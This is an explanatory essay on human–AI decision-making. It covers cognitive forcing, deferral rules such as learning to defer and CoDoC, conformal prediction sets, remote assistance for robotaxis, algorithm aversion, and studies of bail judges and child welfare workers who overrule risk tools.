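A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes the person think about it. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argue that people rarely evaluate each recommendation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent.

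The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then update their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

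| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people with AI still did much worse on these meals than people without it. When the researchers counted the whole answer, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could have been chance. The three designs did not differ significantly.

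Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once, but about 67% with forcing. People who think harder before accepting advice will sometimes reject good advice. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

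In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants rated cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less willing to use it often (3.62 against 3.78). These ratings support a milder conclusion than the paper's summary, which says people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction could end up with the design that misleads its doctors most.

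Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy mental effort, the share of completely right answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. The participants were lay people earning about $2.50 for a short task. Professionals may be more willing to think before they see the advice, as the radiologists' accounts suggest.

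### Advice on request

Showing advice only when experts ask for it avoids unwanted interruptions. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. But an expert who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to ask.

An expert may also stop asking the system for advice because she is busy. Yesil Science's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

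Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for two in three patients at the start of a shift would open it for one in three after four hours and one in eight after eight hours. Yesil Science attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but later hours may also bring more crowding or different patients. The decline over the four weeks suggests that fading novelty also played a part.

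Doctors still used the system sometimes, and the odds that they would were about three times as high for radiology consultations. They may have sensibly chosen the cases where help was worth the effort. However, a tired doctor may need help most when she is least likely to ask for it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of the Penda clinics in Kenya, argues that an accurate model is not enough for successful adoption. The tool also has to fit into the clinicians' workflow, and the organisation has to actively build their understanding and support.

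### Alerts that interrupt

An alert reaches an expert who hasn't thought to ask for advice, which is valuable when a decision is urgent. According to *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, real-time detection of a severe type of heart attack led doctors to reopen the blocked artery sooner.

An alert is more likely to help if it leads directly to an action. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, distinguishes AI built into clinical work from AI that gives passive alerts. In one study it covers, of 20,506 patients, a system's predictions triggered prompts to clinicians, and the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The reviewed studies cover different systems and diseases, so how advice was delivered may not explain all the differences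 in results.

Wrong alerts can cause errors as well as waste time. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

The German screening programme limited this risk by showing its alert only after the radiologist had made a first judgement. In the invented example of 100 cases from the first section, an alert for every disagreement would interrupt the expert 25 times, and she would already have her own answer to compare with the AI's. The method can't help with the five cases where both are wrong, and it requires her to record an answer for every case.

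### Showing when the system is reliable

Experts can judge a recommendation more easily if they know how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of providing this information in an experiment with 272 US adults. Participants guessed whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

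| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The statement about overall accuracy raised the odds of following the AI by 31%, but it was the same for every case, so it didn't indicate which predictions to reject. Someone who followed all the AI's advice would have scored 80%.

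The researchers calculated accuracy for similar people by training a second, simpler model, a decision tree, to predict where the first one would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by features such as age and education, and the display showed how often the AI had been right for the person's group, for example 82.5%. A hospital could do the same with past patients whose diagnoses it had confirmed, but it would need many of them. If the AI had been right for 33 of 40 similar patients, the display would also read 82.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68% or as high as 91%.

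*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article in a medical journal by an overlapping team, applies the experiment to physicians. It emphasises that showing the AI's performance on similar past cases helped, and that it helped especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support the second point well. The researchers chose cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low figure for confidence or accuracy on similar cases, and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either figure followed the AI less when the figure was low, but more when it was misleadingly high, than people who saw only the prediction. Accuracy on similar cases misled people slightly less than confidence did, but the difference was not significant.

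The experiment also used lay people and a task chosen because it needed no expertise. Doctors have more knowledge they can use to question a misleading figure, but they seldom learn within seconds whether they were right. The results are a good reason to test such displays with doctors and to expect little from a statement of overall accuracy. They don't show that past performance is a better guide than a well-calibrated confidence score.

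The display could also adapt to how much the user trusts the assistant. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan, 2025) proposes, for instance, that the assistant add an explanation when trust is low, so that the user considers the advice more carefully. The assistant would first have to estimate the user's trust, but trust questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well.

### Warnings and training

An employer can also try to change how experts treat advice, regardless of what the software displays. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave them advice that was systematically wrong for some samples.

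In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct. Those who read about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also helped people avoid picking up the AI's bias. In the third, participants who received both a warning and AI advice still made more errors than those who worked alone.

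People could do the task well without help, so the AI's advice could do little except mislead them. The experiments show that a warning reduces harm from a bad adviser, but not that it helps people use a good one. A general warning, like a figure for overall accuracy, is the same for every case, so it doesn't identify the cases where the AI is wrong. The wording is easy to change, though, and a developer who has to state an error rate could reasonably write "wrong in 20% of cases".

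Training in AI literacy goes further than a warning, but Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which a language model's errors still misled physicians who had received it. The trial included only trained physicians, so it can't show whether the training reduced their mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when the physicians are trained in AI literacy.

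General training can teach a doctor that language models make convincing mistakes, but she also has to recognise them in her own cases. She might learn more by practising on past cases from her hospital, including some where the system was wrong, and seeing the right answer after each decision. Every group in Behzad's experiment practised this way, so the experiment did not test whether such practice helps.

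## Dividing cases between the system and the expert

An expert who receives advice from an AI system still has to decide every case. Her employer can instead use deferral, in which the system decides some cases alone and passes the rest to her. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this for most chest X-rays because radiologists gained little on average from combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement.

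### When to hand a case over

The simplest rule is for the system to defer whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that this rule takes no account of who receives the case. Suppose a system is often wrong about melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, handing over these cases leads to more wrong diagnoses. The paper proposes "learning to defer", in which the system learns from the expert's record as well as its own. If a judge treats one group unfairly, a fairer system can then keep more of that group's cases. The experiments used simulated decision-makers, so the results are weak evidence about real judges or doctors.

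Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule. If all errors are equally bad, the system should defer when

expert's chance of being right − cost of her time > system's chance of being right

Both chances refer to cases that look like this one to the system. A cost of 0.05 means that the employer would accept five more errors in 100 cases to spare the expert from reading them. Here are three invented cases with that cost:

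| Case | System's chance | Expert's chance | Expert's chance less cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the lung | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Expert |
| Faint fracture | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | System |
| Unusual tumour | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Expert |

The lung case goes to the expert because her 0.80 is higher than the system's 0.70. The system is just as unsure about the fracture, but it keeps that case because the expert would add too little to justify her time. The tumour goes to her even though the system is confident about it, because she would improve on the system enough to be worth asking. Under a fixed rule that refers cases when the system's confidence is below 0.80, she would have received the fracture but not the tumour.

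Mozannar and Sontag train the system to answer and to defer at the same time. They add "defer" to its list of possible answers and use this loss:

loss = −log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of "defer"), with the second term only if the expert was right

In the lung case, leaving out the cost of her time, the loss is lowest when "defer" scores 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.46 and the system's best answer scores 0.70 / 1.85 = 0.38. "Defer" has the higher score, so the expert gets the case. Training both together also helps a simple model that can't learn every kind of case, because its training can focus on the cases the expert finds difficult.

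For each training case, the developer needs the system's input, the right answer and the expert's own decision. Hospitals often have the first two. The expert's own decision is harder to get once experts work with AI advice, because their decisions then partly reflect that advice.

The rule can fail when experts differ in accuracy. Suppose the 0.85 in the lung case is the average of two radiologists, one right 97% of the time and the other 73%. Subtracting 0.05 for their time leaves scores of 0.92 and 0.68, so the system should defer to the first but not the second. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops the theory of sending each case to the most suitable of several experts, but a hospital would need enough past decisions from each expert. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many people, which works to the extent that they tend to make the same mistakes.

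Experts' skills also change. A radiologist may get better at reading fractures, but nobody will find out if the system now handles all the fracture cases. Nobody will find out about the system's errors on cases that no expert sees, either. A hospital can check for both by having the system and the expert separately read a small random sample of cases.

### CoDoC: deferral for medical images

A hospital usually can't retrain a diagnostic system it has bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents CoDoC, a separate program that needs only a confidence score from the system. CoDoC uses past patients' scores, clinicians' verdicts and confirmed diagnoses to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. Few patients share exactly the same score, so it smooths these estimates over nearby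 scores. It then defers to clinicians in the range of scores where they have done better than the AI. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity.

The researchers, most of them at Google, tested CoDoC on past screening mammograms:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| *UK, 25,856 women* | | |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
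| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| *US, 7,074 examinations* | | |
| AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| One reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

The UK result is more convincing for the setting that favours specificity. That setting found about as many cancers as the readers did, cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and reduced readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The other setting found more cancers but lowered specificity by a percentage point, or about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. This counted as no worse under the study's five-point margin, which is generous for a screening test. The US sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers.

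CoDoC worked fairly well with different experts. In the UK data, it had higher sensitivity, specificity or both than every reader whose decisions were not used to train it.

On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. All five systems, used alone, did better than the radiologists. For the two strongest, a more flexible version of CoDoC gained almost nothing even when it was trained on the test cases, which would normally inflate its results. This means no rule that relied only on the confidence score could have helped them much. A hospital could usefully run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

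Deferral therefore helps most while the system and the expert are good at different cases. Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, describe a "zone of uncertainty" as a model approaches human ability, when it is hardest to tell which tasks should go to the model and which to the expert. They offer no data for their framework, but the tuberculosis results fit it. The best split can also change with each new version of the system, so a hospital would have to re-estimate it after an update.

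More recent work has applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* (2025) reports that a system that divided CT scans between a model and radiologists reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring, and deferral depends on differences like this.

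In daily breast screening, the best evidence comes from designs in which a radiologist still reads every examination. The MASAI trial used the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and in the German programme a radiologist read even those the AI had tagged as normal. Dvijotham and colleagues say that CoDoC needs prospective studies to confirm its benefits. Their simulation gave each deferred case the verdict that readers had already reached in ordinary work, so it doesn't show how they would read a workload made up of deferred cases.

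### Narrowing the expert's options

A system can also share a single case with the expert by ruling out most of the possible answers and leaving her to choose from the rest. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a system in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. It requires the expert to choose from the remaining answers, called a prediction set.

The method for building the list, conformal prediction, controls how often the right answer is on it. Suppose a hospital wants that to be 90% of the time:

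1. It takes a trained system that gives each possible diagnosis a score from 0 to 1, and 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known.
2. For each patient, it calculates 1 minus the score of the right diagnosis. A large result means that the system did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.85, which means a score of at least 0.15.

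A system can narrow the possible diagnoses to a short list and let the doctor choose from it. Suppose it gives a new patient 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure, 0.10 for asthma and 0.05 for a blood clot. If only the first two are above the cutoff, the doctor chooses between pneumonia and heart failure. The list is longer when the case is unclear. The cutoff is set using 99 earlier patients, so that the list includes the correct diagnosis for 90% of similar patients on average. For a rare disease, the list may miss the correct diagnosis much more often than 10% of the time.

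A doctor who has to choose from the list can't be right when the answer isn't on it. Her accuracy is

share of lists that contain the answer × how often she then picks it

If an expert is right 76% of the time without help and 95% of the system's lists contain the answer, she has to pick correctly from the lists that contain it more than 80% of the time to benefit (0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80). Shorter lists make the choice easier but leave out the answer more often, so the hospital has to find the length that best balances the two.

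Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people recruited online sort images into 16 categories. The participants were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the AI 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from a list of categories suggested by the AI, while others could also select "Other" and give a different answer. Those who had to choose from the list did better at every competitive setting.

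Choosing "Other" can help only when the correct answer is missing from the system's list and the person knows what it is. If 95% of lists contain the answer, a person who chooses "Other" will usually be wrong unless she can tell when the system has failed. The participants were also less accurate than the AI, so their own ideas were a poor reason to overrule it.

The experiment also produced a quick way to find the best cut-off. With 120 images for calibration, there were 120 possible cut-offs to compare. The researchers assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it. They could therefore infer from one response how that person would have done with many other cut-offs. This lets the search halve the remaining cut-offs at each step and finish in about seven steps instead of 120. The assumption can't be tested directly,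 but participants did better with shorter lists unless the images were very easy.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) also reports experimental evidence that people can make good use of such lists. But De Toni, Okati and colleagues proved in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) that conformal lists generally don't maximize accuracy, partly because the method ignores which answers the expert tends to confuse. If she often mistakes pneumonia for heart failure but never for asthma, removing heart failure from a pneumonia patient's list helps her more than removing asthma. Finding the best lists is computationally very hard, but in simulations using real people's answers, a simple step-by-step method found lists that were nearly as good and beat conformal prediction. Another extension, *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple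 Experts* (2025), uses the lists to choose which of several experts to consult.

Professionals probably wouldn't accept the strict version. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare it to the automatic systems that stop a pilot from taking certain actions. A pilot can usually agree that those actions are dangerous, but a doctor may be convinced that a diagnosis missing from the list is correct, and she is responsible for the result. A hospital could let her choose a diagnosis outside the list but require a second opinion when she does. This would keep some of the benefit if most such choices are mistakes.

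### Experts who help the system

In some work the system acts by itself and asks a person for help only when it is unsure. It can use a prediction set, which is a list of likely answers, to decide when to ask. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot is told to take the blue box to the pharmacy. If its list contains only one box, it picks that box up, and if the list contains two, it asks a member of staff.

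Driverless cars also ask people for help. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the US, employs remote assistants who answer its cars' requests for information. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants don't watch the cars continuously or drive them, and the car's software can reject their advice. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the system advises and a person decides.

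In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so they spent at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, and probably less, since they also wait for requests. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October, so the ratio may have changed.

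Nobody outside the companies that run driverless cars knows how often the cars need help from remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven US companies he asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to say. Without those figures, the public can't tell whether the cars are becoming more independent or the companies are hiring more assistants. Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

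The report also criticises Waymo for basing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Messages from there take 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 within the US. This delay matters more for steering a car than for answering a question about a blocked lane. The report acknowledges that no research has shown what delay would make remote advice dangerous. Whether the assistants know US traffic rules seems a more serious concern.

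The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a human assistant gave it incorrect information. The car followed wrong advice, much as experts do when they overrely on AI. Being able to reject advice helps only if the system can recognise that the advice is wrong, which may be difficult when it asked because it was unsure.

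A system that depends on human help also needs a safe action to take while it waits. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no assistant answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### When experts choose what to delegate

Experts can also decide when to let a system act alone. The trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues studied shows how well skilled people do this. In one part of the game, a moderator read clues that got steadily easier, and any player could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, but a wrong one could lose the team five and shut all its players out of the question. The AI teammates could interrupt too, unless the team muted them for the rest of the game.

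The humans had reason to be careful, because 29.4% of the AIs' answers were wrong, compared with 20.0% of their own. Eight of the nine teams scored more per game by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much. These gains are estimates, because nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question that the AI got wrong first.

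The teams relied mainly on an AI's recent accuracy. They also muted the AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music, and let them answer on literature and military history. This is a rough form of learning to defer, based on the teams' memory of how the AIs had performed.

Teams timed their mutings poorly. Only 9% came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points. The other 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game. One team muted an AI right after it interrupted with the answer "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. One ridiculous mistake is weak evidence about how an AI will do on the next 15 questions, though 90% confidence in a wrong answer is a fair reason to worry.

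A doctor would find it harder than the players did to judge when to delegate, because the players learned at once whether each answer was right. Gor and colleagues recommend letting users turn an AI on and off by topic or difficulty instead of for everything. An employer could use the system's past record to suggest which cases to delegate at first, so that experts don't have to learn its weaknesses by making serious mistakes.

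### Too few experts and too many hard cases

Deferral assumes an expert is free when the system needs one. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

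If ten assistants each need a minute per request, they can answer 600 requests an hour. At 400 requests an hour, hardly anyone waits. If a power cut raises the number to 900, 300 requests are unanswered after an hour, and a car that requests help at that point waits half an hour. Average demand is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs, because a single event can make every car need help at once.

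Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the problem an "operational management failure". More assistants might not have been enough. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. An assistant who deals with one car at a time may not see which cars those are.

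The deferral rule can allow for a shortage of experts by raising the penalty for using an expert's time as the queue grows. In the lung case, the system should stop deferring once the penalty exceeds 0.15, the difference between the expert's chance of being right and its own. This makes sense if a slightly less accurate answer now is better than a good one much later. If the system's own answer would be unsafe, the employer needs staff in reserve instead.

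Deferral can also leave experts with the harder cases, so that their work falls by less than their number of cases. Suppose 100 examinations include 80 easy ones that take a minute each and 20 hard ones that take five minutes each, for a total of 180 minutes. A system that handles all the easy ones removes 80% of the examinations but only 44% of the work. For the same reason, CoDoC's reduction from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7 may overstate the time saved.

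A radiologist who reads only deferred cases may also judge them differently. She will see cancer more often than before and may recall more women, or she may tire sooner without easy cases in between. The deferral rule would then rely on an estimate of her accuracy from when she read easy cases too. A hospital could measure the effect by giving some radiologists only deferred cases and others the same cases mixed with easy ones. If the mixture helps, the hospital would have to give up some of the time saved by deferral.

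## What happens when experts overrule the system

Employers and laws often let experts overrule a system, even where it could decide a case alone. This power makes experts more willing to use the system, which is useful if the system is good. It also changes the decisions, and studies of bail judges and child welfare workers seem to have opposite findings on whether the changed decisions are better.

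### How a little control increases acceptance

In the experiments behind *Algorithm Aversion*, people had to use all of a model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let some people change the forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they began, most had to choose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Some could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, while others could make limited changes. Two online experiments, with 1,040 and 816 people, offered similar choices.

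| What people could change if they chose the model | Test scores, laboratory | Airline passengers, online | Test scores, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% chose it | 47% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to a tenth of the scale | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to a twentieth | – | – | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to a fiftieth | – | – | 68% |
| Any ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |

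About as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, averaging 5.0 percentiles with a limit of 10, 2.6 with a limit of 5, and 1.3 with a limit of 2. In both test-score experiments, people who could adjust each forecast made smaller errors than those who couldn't make any changes, because more of them used the model.

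In the airline experiment, people who could replace ten forecasts made larger changes and were no more accurate than people who could change nothing. A limit on the size of each change therefore seems safer than a limit on the number of changes. In a fourth experiment, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to use it again.

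The participants were mostly students and online workers, not experts in the task. Many of the 149 professional forecasters in a survey cited by Dietvorst and colleagues also ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight, but the survey can't show whether being able to make small adjustments would change their minds. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial in US child protection, provides the closest evidence from professionals. Staff consulted a risk score in at least 73% of decisions, though they were free to ignore it or not look at it. Every team had this freedom, so the trial can't show how much it contributed to their use of the score. An expert responsible for the result may also want to make more than a token change, because she must be able to reject advice she believes is dangerous.

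### When an override improves the decision

Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reverses 100 of its answers at random. On average, she corrects 20 errors and creates 80 new ones, so the number of right answers falls from 800 to 740.

If all errors are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the answers she overrides are wrong. This is Campagner and colleagues' condition of human correction. This algorithm is wrong in 20% of cases, so the answers she overrides must be wrong more than two and a half times as often as answers picked at random. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, they would have to be wrong more than ten times as often.

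Errors often have different costs. Overriding then helps if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

where *p* is the share of overridden answers that were wrong, *B* is the benefit of correcting a wrong answer and *H* is the harm of reversing a right one. Suppose that leaving a child in danger is four times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. A worker who investigates against the algorithm's advice then needs to be right more than 20% of the time. One who drops a case that the algorithm wanted investigated needs to be right more than 80% of the time.

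The expert also needs stronger evidence to overrule the algorithm when its confidence is higher. If its probabilities are well calibrated, 60% confidence means the odds that it is wrong are 40 to 60. When wrongly overruling it would be as harmful as wrongly accepting its answer, she needs information that multiplies those odds by more than 1.5. At 95% confidence, the odds are 5 to 95, and she needs a factor of more than 19. A vague impression is rarely that strong, but the discovery that the file belongs to another patient could be.

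An employer may be right to allow overrides even if they make the final decisions less accurate than the algorithm's. Suppose that, on the same set of cases, an expert gets 700 right on her own and the algorithm gets 800 right, but she would refuse to use an algorithm she couldn't overrule. If she is allowed to overrule it, she gets 740 right, which is 60 fewer than if she had accepted all its answers but 40 more than without it.

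### Bail judges

A US bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrule a risk algorithm. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

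The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and the current charge. It recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge may overrule the algorithm just because she prefers to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

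Judges had jailed some of those low-scoring people, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges. The court's shift system assigns cases almost at random, so judges on similar shifts receive similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct among 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 13.5%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, the estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom many judges would jail. The researchers repeated this for a range of score cut-offs to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. They then corrected for chance variation in the judges' records.

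An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At the same release rate, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by choosing at random which defendants to release. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. The judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

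These results depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. With no assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the lines don't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants. In a more cautious version, which extends the lines only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

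Some judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violent crimes even if that meant more missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the others' poor results.

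### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers, however, were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups treated the facts in the algorithm's formula in much the same way. The researchers trained one model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked.

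The weaker judges were less willing to release people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a reported threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. They also required money bail 10 percentage points more often. The better judges more often set conditions that addressed a defendant's problems, such as treatment for addiction.

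The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to shocking cases. After a defendant came to court who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and financial resources. The survey is small, and Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive.

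Judges' records in the first half of their cases predicted their records in the second half, which suggests a lasting difference in skill. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who is in the best 10%, so a city could not simply let that group override the algorithm and forbid the others.

Judges are free to ignore such tools, which also limits the tools' influence. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes from the existing evidence that their effect on bail and sentencing decisions is modest or nonexistent.

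### Child welfare workers in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version used county records to predict whether a child would enter foster care or whether someone would report the family again. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, but a supervisor could waive the requirement.

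For more than a year, a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

| Reports | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, but it should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
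| All reports marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers investigated far more of the reports whose risk the tool had underestimated. Their choices also look sensible given what investigators later found. Among investigated reports scored 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

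But the workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They could still see the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and judging mainly from the records would have produced much the same pattern. The workers were less successful when the score was too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones.

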